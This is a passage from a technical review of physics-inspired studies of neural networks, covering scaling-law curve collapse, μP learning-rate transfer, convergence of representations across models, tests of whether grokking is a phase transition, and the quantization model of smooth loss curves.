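A short calculation explains why, starting from Hoffmann's formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. At the compute-optimal split, α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β, so the data term at the end of training is α/β times the size term. Suppose that the formula also holds partway through a run. After a fraction x of the training, the data term is larger than its final value by a factor x^(−β), while the size term is unchanged. Dividing by the final reducible loss cancels A, B, N and D:

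ℓ(x) = (α·x^(−β) + β) / (α + β).

With the refitted Chinchilla exponents (α = 0.348 and β = 0.366), a model of any size would have a reducible loss 64 per cent above its final value after a tenth of training and 14 per cent above it halfway through.

This calculation assumes power laws and derives the collapse from them. Qiu and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If smooth curves collapse exactly once a constant is subtracted, the compute-optimal losses minus that constant must follow a power law. They had estimated the irreducible loss E beforehand from the final losses, and the collapse was best when they subtracted that value. The collapse is therefore a useful check on estimates of E, which is otherwise hard to measure.

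The formula fits well only when the learning rate (the size of each training step) stays constant. In practice, developers usually reduce it towards the end of training, which bends the curve away from a power law. The curves for different model sizes still collapsed onto a single curve, whose shape depended on the learning-rate schedule. The group explained this with a simple model in which reducing the learning rate removes part of the loss caused by noise in the training steps. They measured the ratio of this noise to the reducible loss, rather than deriving it, and found that it depends on the fraction of training completed but hardly on model size. A schedule therefore changes the curves of all sizes by nearly the same factor.

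Reducing the learning rate also made the collapse much tighter. For up to the last half of training, the rescaled curves of different models varied less than the reducible loss of a single model did between random seeds (the numbers that determine its initial weights and, in some experiments, the order of its data). Qiu and colleagues called this supercollapse.

Part of the effect comes from the rescaling. A run whose loss is slightly high by chance halfway through tends to finish slightly high too, and dividing by its own final loss cancels this shared deviation. Only the noise added between the two points remains, and this is small when the learning rate is small. Dividing by the average final loss over several runs would have left as much variation as there is between seeds. The result at a constant learning rate is therefore easier to interpret. In that case, the rescaled curves varied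 about as much as a single model did between seeds, so size itself made little difference.

The collapse is sensitive to mistakes in scaling up. For the chess models, the best amount of data grew as N^1.02. When the group used N^1.2 instead, the largest model received about 45 per cent too much data relative to the smallest, and its rescaled curve shifted downward. In a test on fully connected networks, the group used the same learning rate at every width instead of reducing it for wider networks. The curves no longer collapsed, even among small networks whose final losses were almost identical.

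Developers could use this sensitivity to find badly chosen settings before an expensive run. But a failed collapse is evidence against a shared curve only if researchers first chose the settings by some other method, as Qiu's group did when it estimated the best amount of data from the losses.

The group calls these experiments a proof of concept, and the sizes cover only a factor of eight. Adding layers instead of width also gave a fairly good collapse, with a small shift the group could not explain. The shape of the shared curve depends on the dataset, the architecture and the training method. The result therefore resembles the finite-size scaling of a single magnet more than the universality that connects magnets with fluids.

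### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Qiu's group set the learning rate for each width with μP (maximal update parametrization), which Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues developed in 2021. μP is a practical use of the infinite-size limit. Finding a good learning rate takes many trial runs, which are too expensive with the largest models, so developers want to find the best value on a small model and reuse it on the large one.

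A unit in a network adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. At the start of training, the weights are random with variance 1/n, so positive and negative terms largely cancel, and the size of the sum does not depend on n. With Adam, the most common training method, each step changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η. Many of these changes push the sum in the same direction, so the sum changes by an amount proportional to n·η. With a fixed η, doubling the width n would double the effect of each step.

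μP therefore sets η = η₀/n for most of the weights, with separate rules for the first and last layers. The effect of a step then no longer depends on the width, and networks of increasing width approach a common limit. If a small network is already close to this limit, the best η₀ for it should also be nearly the best for a much wider one. In Qiu's test with a fixed learning rate, the widths ranged from 384 to 2,048, so the widest network had a learning rate 5.3 times as high as μP would have given it.

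This prediction could fail, and it saves developers money when it holds. But developers still have to find the best η₀ by trial, and changing the number of layers requires a further rule. The standard theory also keeps the length of training fixed as the width grows, and small differences between widths build up during a long run. Qiu and colleagues suggest that their collapse reveals another limit, in which model size and training time grow together, but nobody has derived it from the equations of training.

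Simon and colleagues compare μP to scaling analysis in physics, which lets engineers test ships and aircraft using small models. Peraza Coppola and colleagues connect it to renormalization. In simulations of their theory, 500 training examples gave larger errors than 1,000 with the same settings. When they used the renormalization equations to calculate new values of κ and U for the smaller dataset, its errors matched those of the larger one for the components that both could represent. This works as a demonstration, but a developer cannot simply adjust U.

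### Convergence of internal representations

Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, called a representation of that input. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that the representations of different networks are converging, even when one network learns from images and another from text. They proposed that the networks approach a shared statistical model of reality, and named the hypothesis after Plato's theory of ideal forms.

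The main test by Huh's group used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They found each picture's 10 nearest neighbours according to a vision model, and each caption's 10 nearest neighbours according to a language model. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that a picture and its caption share, which would be about 0.01 by chance. More capable language models had higher scores. The group also tried centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items, and found only a very weak trend.

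The size of the networks can distort such scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA gives wider networks higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. If each of n items is represented by d random numbers, the expected score is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.43 at a width of 768 and 0.80 at a width of 4,096. Representations in real networks are less random, so the distortion is smaller, but it still grows with width. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs that could match by chance.

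Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions among the pictures and repeating the analysis many times. They counted only the similarity above a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceeded. Across 204 pairs of models, this reduced the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other but not on the overall arrangement. They also noted that a lack of evidence for global convergence does not prove there is none.

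Besides working at a different scale from CKA, counting shared neighbours ignores exact distances, whereas CKA depends on numerical similarities. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated these two differences by using the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. The fraction of links that two models share still increased with model size after the correction for chance. But when the group also required distances to match, with a tolerance at which a 10 per cent mismatch reduced a link's weight to 0.39, only 39 per cent of the neighbour score and 35 per cent of the tree score remained. Stricter matching also flattened the trend with model size.

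The spanning tree may not be a good test of global structure, because it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour and so overlaps with the local measure. *From Plato to Aristotle*, a reply from October 2026, found that the tree score mostly repeats the agreement on nearest neighbours. Models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but the share showed no clear trend with model size. The reply also found that the corrected CKA trend kept its direction in the middle and last layers when the data were prepared as in Huh's study, so it leaves global convergence an open question.

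The neighbour test's score also depends on the number of items. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with larger collections in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may be the few other vehicles for both models. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbours can be cars in the same pose, while the language model's are captions about the same make of car. Two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, continued to agree as the collection grew.

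Agreement between images and text also remained stable when Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, keeping it at 1 per cent of all items. This suggests that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1 per cent, so the "local" agreement that survived Gröger's correction may be fairly coarse too. The trend with language ability also levelled off for recent models.

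Networks may behave alike partly because their developers make similar choices. Simon and colleagues observe that universal behaviour became more common as practitioners settled on the same best practices, and similar designs and training data could be enough to make networks resemble each other. Comparing networks that differ only in design, or only in training data, would help to separate the causes.

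Simon and colleagues list shared representations alongside critical phenomena and renormalization in physics, but the parallel is weak so far. A physicist who knows the fixed point for a class of magnets can calculate the exponent that a new member should have. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that there is no consensus on what networks' representations should converge to. Without a predicted limit, researchers can measure whether two networks have become more alike, but not how close either is to that limit.

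## Grokking and the tests of whether it is a phase transition

Papers on grokking routinely call it a phase transition. Most early papers relied on steep curves from networks of a single size, which cannot distinguish a phase transition from a crossover. In 2026 several groups applied stricter tests from physics and got mixed results.

### Memorising the table, then learning the rule

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on arithmetic tables. One table was addition modulo 97, in which the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, so 60 + 50 = 13. The network trains on a random fraction of the table's 97² = 9,409 sums and has to fill in the rest. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it can learn what a symbol means only from the sums that contain it.

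The best-known run in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed very low until about 100,000 steps and approached 100% only near a million. With much more training data, accuracy on seen and unseen examples rose almost together.

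The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. On a harder table, which combines rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues varied the share of entries used for training between about 25 and 30 per cent. Each percentage point removed lengthened the median time to success by 40 to 50 per cent. At 45 per cent per point, removing five points makes training take more than six times as long.

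Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network computes once it has learned addition modulo p. It places each number a on a circle at an angle w·a, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number. It then combines two numbers with a rule from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).

Angles wrap around as modular sums do, so the network can give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the correct one. With p = 113 and k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so the network uses several values of k to separate them.

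Nanda and colleagues also followed this algorithm as it formed. One of their progress measures, restricted loss, is the network's loss after they remove everything from its output except the few frequencies that the finished network uses. Restricted loss fell smoothly before test accuracy jumped, so the network was building the algorithm gradually while its test accuracy barely changed. Computing this measure requires knowing the final frequencies, so it is better suited to explaining a jump afterwards than to forecasting one.

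### Sudden in time or sharp in the amount of data

Discussions of grokking often conflate sudden learning during training with a sharp change in the outcome when an experimenter varies a control parameter, such as the fraction of the table used for training. Only the second would be a phase transition in the sense that applies to magnets and fluids.

Learning can look sudden without any phase transition. Suppose the useful part of a network's output starts at a millionth of its final size and doubles every 1,000 steps. It takes about 17,000 steps to reach a tenth of its final size and only about 3,300 more to reach full size. The growth is smooth throughout, but accuracy would stay flat for a long time and then jump.

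Experimenters can also remove the delay without changing the data. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) describes networks with the same architecture and regularization, trained on the same 70 per cent of an addition table, whose initial weights were multiplied by various factors. The networks grokked when the factor was above about 0.4 and learned in the ordinary way when it was below. The delay may also fade as the task grows. In *Emergence via Phase Transitions* (2026), networks that had just finished memorising got about 38 per cent of unseen sums right when p was 41 or less, but about 76 per cent when p was 97.

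The outcome depends on the amount of training data. For p = 113, Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on 10 or 20 per cent of the table did not generalize within 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set). Networks grokked at 30 to 50 per cent and generalized immediately from 60 per cent. Grokking therefore occurs in a range just above the fraction at which networks start to generalize.

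One explanation for such a threshold needs no physics. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) attributes it to Varma and colleagues, who compared the efficiency of memorising with that of the general algorithm. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, while the algorithm requires weights of the same size however many examples there are. Above some critical amount of data, the algorithm therefore needs smaller weights than memorising does, and weight decay favours it.

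A limit on training time can also produce an apparent threshold. If each percentage point of data removed from the training set lengthens the time to success by 45 per cent, a run ten times longer lowers the smallest fraction of the data that suffices by about six points. In any experiment that stops after a fixed number of steps, a network that fails at some fraction may need more time.

### Physical accounts of the delay

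Physicists disagree about what keeps a network in its memorised solution, and their accounts imply different ways to shorten the delay.

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel proposed that grokking in two-layer networks is a first-order transition. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (Opus and Lu, 2026) summarizes their theory as likening the network after grokking to the mixed phase that follows such a transition. In a first-order transition, two competing states are each stable against small disturbances, as when very pure water stays liquid below its freezing point. For a network, the two states would be memorizing and generalizing, with a barrier between them. Near the boundary, some runs should end in one state and some in the other, with few in between. The outcome should also depend on where a run started, an effect called hysteresis.

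Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, attribute the delay to the time a network needs to cross a barrier in the loss. Training usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, and the randomness occasionally pushes the weights over the barrier. The strength of this noise acts as a temperature proportional to η/B, where η is the learning rate and B the batch size. A standard formula for escape by thermal noise then gives the average delay τ:

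ln τ = constant + (barrier height)/(temperature), so ln τ grows linearly with B/η.

If a barrier multiplies a network's waiting time by ten at some noise strength, doubling the batch size raises that factor to a hundred, and doubling the batch size again raises it to ten thousand.

They tested this on a three-layer linear network with 170 weights and two features to learn. They varied the learning rate tenfold but kept the batch size at 64, so half of the predicted relation remains untested. A straight line explained 99.1 per cent of the variation in ln τ. But they had deliberately trapped the network by starting it from weights trained under stronger regularization. It then took about 5,500 epochs to learn the second feature, whereas a network started from random weights, as is normal in grokking experiments, took about 10.

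Full-batch training is a more serious problem for this account. When every step uses all the training examples, there is no sampling noise, so the account predicts an infinite delay. Yet networks grok under full-batch training in several of the experiments described here. Ersoy and Wiesner allow for this by suggesting that "grokking" may cover several distinct mechanisms.

Zhang and colleagues compared grokking to the slow relaxation of a glass. A liquid that cools too fast freezes into a disordered state, then moves very slowly towards a more stable one. In their comparison, the network memorises too quickly and then drifts towards the general solution. Ersoy and Wiesner report that Zhang's group looked for the entropy barrier that Rubin's account describes and found none. Without a barrier, the delay can still be long, but there is no sharp boundary between two states.

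The most precise measured law for the grokking delay is based on the size of the weights. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular addition and recorded the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. The norm rose while the network memorised and then fell under weight decay. For addition modulo 59, the networks grokked when the norm reached about 55, and this value varied by only 1 to 2 per cent as the fraction of examples used for training ranged from 0.30 to 0.65.

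That regularity suggests a critical norm that a network must reach, so Truong's group tested it by rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. The networks grokked at every value tested for p = 59, but at very different times:

| Norm relative to its usual value at grokking | Median steps to grok |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

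Up to a relative norm ρ of 1.15, the delay grows as e^(7.5ρ), so a norm 10 per cent larger roughly doubles it. The same exponent fitted the results for four primes from 41 to 71. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the delay by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

The norm therefore sets the speed of learning and is not a threshold. No network at a relative norm of 1.30 grokked within 20,000 steps, and Truong and colleagues had earlier concluded that a high norm prevents grokking, but most of the same networks grokked by 30,000 steps. The law is an empirical fit, and the group did not derive its exponent. For an attention model, the exponent was about 15 without layer normalization (a step that rescales the signals inside a network), and the law largely broke down with layer normalization. The network in Power's best-known run also grokked without weight decay, so a shrinking norm cannot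 be the cause in every case.

### A finite-size test

None of these laws shows whether the outcome changes sharply with the amount of data. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with finite-size scaling in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. Their control parameter was f, the fraction of the addition table used for training, and their system size was the prime p. They used the same transformer design throughout, with two layers and a width of 128. They argued that changing the width or depth would create a different system, whereas changing p only changes the size of the task within the same family.

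Their order parameter describes the network's internal activity instead of its accuracy. They ran each trained network on sums it had not seen, recorded 128 internal numbers for each sum, and calculated how the variance of these numbers divides among independent directions. The order parameter is

m = ln( variance in the five strongest directions / variance in all the others ).

The quantity m is zero if the five strongest directions account for half of the variance, and 2.2 if they account for 90 per cent. The algorithm for modular addition uses only a few frequencies, so m should be large when a network has learned it.

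The test had several steps, and a failure at any of them would have counted against a transition. Bi and colleagues first checked that the curve of m against f became steeper as p grew, which it did. They then calculated a ratio that physicists call a Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets denote averages over 50 networks with different random seeds. U is 2/3 if all the networks have the same m, and 0 if m follows a bell curve around zero. At a critical point a system has no typical scale, so this ratio should be the same for every large enough size. Curves of U against f for different primes should therefore cross at a single fraction. They did cross close together, near f = 0.39.

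Near a phase transition, small causes have large effects, so results should vary most from seed to seed. The peak in this variation should keep growing with p, whereas in a crossover it levels off. To distinguish the two, Bi and colleagues fitted the height of the peak with a power law, which grows without limit, and with a curve proportional to 1 − e^(−bp), which levels off.

They compared the two fits by AIC, a score that rewards a small error and penalizes extra constants. Both curves have two constants, so the difference in AIC depends only on the squared errors and the number of points. The first sweep, with one point for each of the 13 primes, gave a difference of 11.4 in favour of the power law, which means its squared error was 2.4 times smaller. A second sweep of six points, with larger primes and fractions closer to the crossing, gave a difference of 16.8, which means the power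 law's squared error was about 16 times smaller.

| | First sweep | Second sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Training fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Crossing fraction | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference in favour of a transition | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest U, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

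The last row is evidence about whether the transition is continuous or first-order. U becomes strongly negative when a minority of networks have a large m and the rest are near zero. For example, U would be −0.67 if a fifth of the networks had the same large m and the others had an m of zero. A negative minimum that deepens with size therefore suggests two coexisting states, as Rubin's account predicts. But Bi and colleagues found that the values of m for individual networks near the boundary formed a single peak, and they left the order of the transition unresolved.

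They also tried and failed to extract critical exponents. Estimates of one exponent ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which primes they compared. Without stable exponents, nobody can assign grokking to a universality class.

### How much the test depends on its choices

The rival curve, 1 − e^(−bp), is easy to beat because it can never grow faster than p. It rises in proportion to p at first and then levels off. If the peak grows faster than p up to p = 397 but levels off at larger p, this comparison would wrongly favour a transition. Bi and colleagues describe the comparison as a test against one simple alternative, not every possible crossover.

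The primes of Bi and colleagues also cover a narrow range of sizes, from 53 to 397. A ring of Ising spins has a crossover and no phase transition, but measurements over this range would not reveal that at a coupling of K = 4. The slope of the ring's magnetization against a weak field grows from 53 to 395 as the ring grows from 53 to 397 spins, and the slope levels off only when it reaches 2,981.

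The prime p may not be the right measure of size. In the physicists' calculation of the perceptron's jump to perfect generalization, the number of weights grew with the number of examples. Here the network's width stays at 128 while the table grows 56-fold from the smallest prime to the largest. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports that smaller networks need more data to grok, so a network of fixed width may need a larger fraction of the table as p grows. Bi and colleagues expect this problem only well beyond their range of primes, but their crossing moved from 0.390 to 0.418 when they added larger primes.

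Training time could have the same effect. Every run stopped after at most 40,000 steps of up to 512 examples each. At a fraction of 0.4, this allows more than 10,000 passes through the training set for p = 53 but only about 325 for p = 397. Networks with large primes may therefore have failed at low fractions because they were not trained for long enough. Repeating the second sweep with a much higher step limit would show whether the boundary moves.

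A fixed critical fraction may not exist in the limit of infinite p. Mohamadi and colleagues proved in *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) that a network whose features stay close to their random starting point needs a constant fraction of the table to generalize. Networks that learn features can generalize from far fewer examples. If the number they need grows more slowly than p², the required fraction shrinks towards zero as p grows, and a boundary near 0.4 would reflect the training procedure more than the task.

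Other experiments confirm that the boundary depends on the procedure. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports grokking for p = 97 with only 20 per cent of the table, and Truong's networks grokked with 30 per cent for p = 59. Bi and colleagues themselves found that the boundary shifts with the strength of weight decay. The values 0.39 and 0.42 are therefore not constants of modular addition, though this is not evidence against a phase transition.

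Two smaller choices also limit the precision. All 50 networks in each condition trained on the same random selection of sums, so an unusually easy or hard selection would affect them all. The zero of m also depends on the choice to count five directions, and moving the zero changes U. This problem doesn't arise for a magnet, because symmetry fixes the zero. Counting three directions gave the same conclusion, but counting ten weakened the separation.

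The other operations provide a rough check on the error. An earlier analysis of the first sweep placed the crossings at 0.411 for addition, 0.431 for multiplication and 0.465 for subtraction. Power and colleagues point out that multiplication modulo p without zero is the same task as addition modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed. Addition and multiplication should therefore have nearly the same crossing, so the 0.02 gap between them suggests how far off a single estimate may be.

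The test supports the claim that the boundary sharpens over the primes tested. It does not yet show that it would become infinitely sharp, because the network's width, the training limit and the shape of the alternative curve could each have affected the result.

### Renormalization and avalanches

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, also took p as the size of the system, but used training time as the control parameter. They trained 30 two-layer networks with 500 hidden units on addition modulo 97. The units of a layer have no positions, so the researchers arranged them on a line with strongly coupled units close together. They defined the coupling between two units by how strongly a change in one alters the effect of the other on the loss. To describe the networks at a coarser scale, they merged neighbouring units in pairs and measured how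 the average couplings changed.

They used 65 combinations of training time and weight decay to fit two growth factors for the renormalization step, then converted these into five critical exponents. They estimated the same exponents separately from how the weights, the loss and the time of success varied between runs. The two sets of estimates differed by 1.2 to 9.7 per cent. For example, the variation in the time of success should shrink with the prime p as p^(−1/ν). The renormalization step gave ν = 1.44, and measurements across seven primes gave ν = 1.40.

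This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Three of the direct estimates used different stretches of training (epochs 107 to 133 for one and 180 to 256 for another), and the comparison gives no margins of error. The nearest units on the line were only 2.1 times as strongly coupled as the farthest, so the line hardly resembles a chain with short-range forces. The formulas still treat it as one-dimensional, like the Ising chain, which has no phase transition. The weight fluctuations peaked at epoch 118, but accuracy rose fastest at epoch 145. Shrinking variation is not by itself a sign of criticality, because results based on more examples usually vary less.

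Another claim is that networks drive themselves to a critical point, as in self-organized criticality. Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, linked the weights of a network at random and looked for avalanches in its gradients. A weight whose gradient is among the largest 10 per cent passes part of that gradient to the weights linked to it, which may then do the same. The size of the largest avalanche grows as N^D, where N is the number of weights. In networks learning XOR (whether exactly one of two inputs is on), D rose from 0.90 to 1.20 as they learned. The networks trained on all four possible inputs, so there were no unseen examples and no grokking in the usual sense.

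Wang cited a companion study as confirming the identical pattern in modular addition, but that study, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026), reports that D fell from 1.12 to 0.92 instead of rising. Wang interprets both the rise and the fall as attraction towards a shared critical point at D = 1. But random gradients also give D close to 1, which is unsurprising because a tenth of the weights start an avalanche in every network, whatever its size. A theory that allows D to cross this value in either direction is hard to refute. The more useful result may be that, 100 to 200 epochs before accuracy rose, D differed between runs that later grokked and runs that did not. This comparison is also uncertain, because the two groups contained networks of different widths.

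### A test that failed its own checks

Opus and Lu asked whether independently trained networks end up in similar or different solutions. To study a spin glass, physicists compare several copies of the same system and plot the distribution of overlaps between pairs. A single narrow peak means the copies share one kind of state, and a broad or many-peaked distribution means there are many kinds. Opus and Lu preregistered their analysis and trained 64 networks on tables for p = 113, including 16 networks trained on random labels, from which no network could generalize. They planned to compare the overlaps before and after grokking.

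A network's hidden units can swap places without changing what it computes, so the units of two networks must be matched before comparing their weights. The matching program reordered the weights but not the biases (constants added to each unit), which changed what the network computed. A control had missed the error because it used the same faulty program to scramble and restore a network. The registered limit on rounding errors was also about 57 times stricter than the arithmetic could be expected to meet, and every pair of networks failed it.

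The registered result was therefore "undetermined". The spread of the overlaps increased 5.6-fold after grokking, but the faulty matching affects that number too. Opus and Lu had set their validity checks beforehand and published the failures, so readers know not to treat the increase as evidence of a glassy phase.

Their record of which networks grokked is unaffected. None of 16 networks grokked when trained on 25 per cent of the table, 11 of 16 did with 30 per cent, and all 16 did with 40 per cent. Each fraction used a different random selection of sums, so the amount of data may not be the only cause of the difference. The 11 networks that grokked with 30 per cent did so between epochs 28,861 and 37,838. Training stopped at epoch 40,000, so some of the other five might have grokked with more time, which would move the apparent boundary.

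### What physics added, and how far it carries

Researchers worked out what a grokking network learns by reverse-engineering networks, without using any theory of phase transitions. Physics contributed a way to test whether grokking is a phase transition, and Bi and colleagues showed how such a test could succeed or fail. But they measured the critical fraction after training the networks, whereas physicists had calculated where the perceptron's jump occurs.

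Some calculations of grokking in modular addition start from the training equations, and others from explicit solutions. In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), Gromov used a small, simple model to predict how much data a network needs in order to grok fairly quickly. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, derived three stages of learning for two-layer networks. First, the output layer fits the training examples using the hidden layer's random features. The remaining error then carries information about the correct answers back to the hidden units, and each unit moves towards a peak of an energy function. Each peak is a useful feature, which for modular addition is a single frequency. In the last stage, the units influence one another and fill in missing features.

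In this theory, the amount of data determines whether the peaks for general features survive or give way to peaks that only help with memorising. Tian reports that the boundary derived from the theory agrees well with experiments. The energy function is a tool from physics, but here it follows from the equations of training rather than from an analogy with matter. Ersoy and Wiesner's escape law could also become a real prediction if someone changed the batch size in a standard grokking experiment and found the expected delay.

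How much of this applies beyond arithmetic is uncertain. Researchers have produced delayed generalization on images, text and molecules, but often by starting training with unusually large weights. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) extends the search for a critical amount of data to film and business reviews, again with a set-up chosen to produce grokking. Power and colleagues noted from the start that the effect is much stronger on their tables than on natural data.

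Modular addition has a finite table and an exact rule, so a network can memorise its training examples and later reach zero error on the rest. Text has no such rule, and its irreducible loss is above zero. Large language models also see most of their training text only once or a few times, so they rarely fit it perfectly before they generalise. Sudden steps occur in language-model training, but the delay law and the critical fractions come from networks that had memorised their training set first. Text also has no counterpart to the prime p, which researchers would need to repeat the finite-size test on a language model.

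## How sudden learning steps add up to a smooth curve

A small network can learn an arithmetic rule abruptly, as in grokking, yet the loss of a language model falls along a smooth curve as the model and its training data grow. Both can be true if a large network learns many separate things, each suddenly but at a different time. The loss averages over all of them, so the many small steps look like a smooth decline.

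### Linear networks that learn in steps

Each unit in a deep linear network outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, without applying a nonlinear function. Such a network can compute nothing that a single layer could not, but the extra layers change the course of training. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations for a network with one hidden layer. They split the relation between inputs and outputs into independent components, each with a strength s. In a dataset of living things, a strong component might separate plants from animals, and a weaker one birds from fish.

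The network stores its estimate of each component as a product u = a·b, where a is a weight leading into the hidden layer and b a weight leading out of it. Training lowers the error (s − ab)². The gradient for a is proportional to b and the gradient for b is proportional to a, so while both are small, neither changes much. If they start out equal, the estimate obeys

du/dt = 2u(s − u),

with time measured in units of the inverse learning rate. In a single-layer network the factor 2u is missing, and learning starts at full speed.

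If u starts at one millionth, then for a component of strength 1 it reaches 10 per cent of its final value at time 5.8 and 90 per cent at time 8.0. For a component of strength 0.5, it reaches those levels at 10.9 and 15.3. Between 8.0 and 10.9 the loss hardly changes, although the second component is growing exponentially.

The solution assumes uncorrelated inputs and starting weights chosen so that the components do not interfere. Saxe and colleagues found that linear networks with small random starting weights followed it closely. A network with tanh units also followed it closely on the same data, though Saxe and colleagues expect that result to depend on the problem. Simon and colleagues count deep linear networks among the solvable cases of deep learning and compare them to the harmonic oscillator and the Ising model in physics.

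Each step is a crossover in training time, not a phase transition. The number of hidden units does not appear in the equation, so a larger network with the same starting value of u follows the same smooth curve.

With many components, the steps merge. If the k-th component has strength 1/k, its rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes 2.2k units of time, while successive components are learned about 6 units apart. From about the third component on, each step therefore overlaps with the next. Component k is learned at a time roughly proportional to k, so the number n of components learned by time t is roughly proportional to t. The remaining error is the sum of 1/k² over all k above n, which is about 1/n. The loss therefore falls approximately as 1/t, a power law, although every component follows an S-shaped curve.

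### Skills learned whole

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that language models learn in a similar way. They assumed that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills, which they call quanta, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. The share of predictions that need the k-th skill falls as a power law,

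p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1),

where ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, which makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose that the average loss on predictions that need a given skill is b before the model learns it and a afterwards. Once the model has learned the first n skills, the excess loss comes from all the others. Their shares add up in the same way as the unlearned directions in the spectral theory of the exponent, which gives

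L_n ≈ a + (b − a)·n^(−α) / (α·ζ(α+1)).

For example, with α = 0.5, a model with 100 skills lacks the skill it needs for 7.7 per cent of predictions, and a model with 10,000 skills for 0.77 per cent. Each new skill removes about α/n of the remaining excess, which is 0.5 per cent after 100 skills and 0.005 per cent after 10,000. These drops are too small to see as steps.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model size N, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α). For data, Michaud and colleagues assumed that a model needs a minimum number of examples of each skill to learn it. A skill used a tenth as often then requires ten times as much data, and the excess loss falls with the amount of data D as D^(−α/(α+1)).

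They tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each input had a label naming the subtask and a string of 100 bits, and the network had to decide whether the three bits assigned to that subtask contained an odd number of ones. The subtask frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly.

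The measured exponents did not match the theory exactly. For training time, the theory predicts 0.29 and the experiment gave 0.45. The theory assumes that the time to learn a subtask scales as its frequency to the power −1. The measured power was −0.81, but correcting for this raises the prediction only to about 0.35. The finite number of subtasks may explain some of the remaining gap, since the loss falls faster than a power law as a network runs out of subtasks to learn.

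### Looking for the skills in language models

Nobody has a list of skills for real text, so Michaud and colleagues looked for signs of them in the Pythia models, which have 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. They tracked how the loss on individual tokens changed with model size. For some tokens the loss dropped at a single size, but for most it improved at several. They suggest that most tokens depend on several skills. They acknowledge that learning could instead be gradual throughout, and that some of the sharp drops could be chance differences between training runs, since they had only one run at each size.

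They also tried to measure how often the smallest model uses each skill. They took 10,000 tokens that it predicted confidently and grouped those whose losses had similar gradients, assuming that similar gradients indicate the same internal mechanism. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The loss of the first six Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083, so the sizes of the groups should fall with rank as a power law of slope −1.083. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

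This agreement is weak evidence, because the uncertainty allows any α between about 0.04 and 0.44, which includes both Kaplan's exponent for model size and the refitted Chinchilla value. The method also missed the true slope on the group's artificial task, giving about −1.1 instead of −1.4. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that researchers can identify the quanta only after training, that many do not correspond to skills a person would recognise, and that the model does not account for how some skills build on others.

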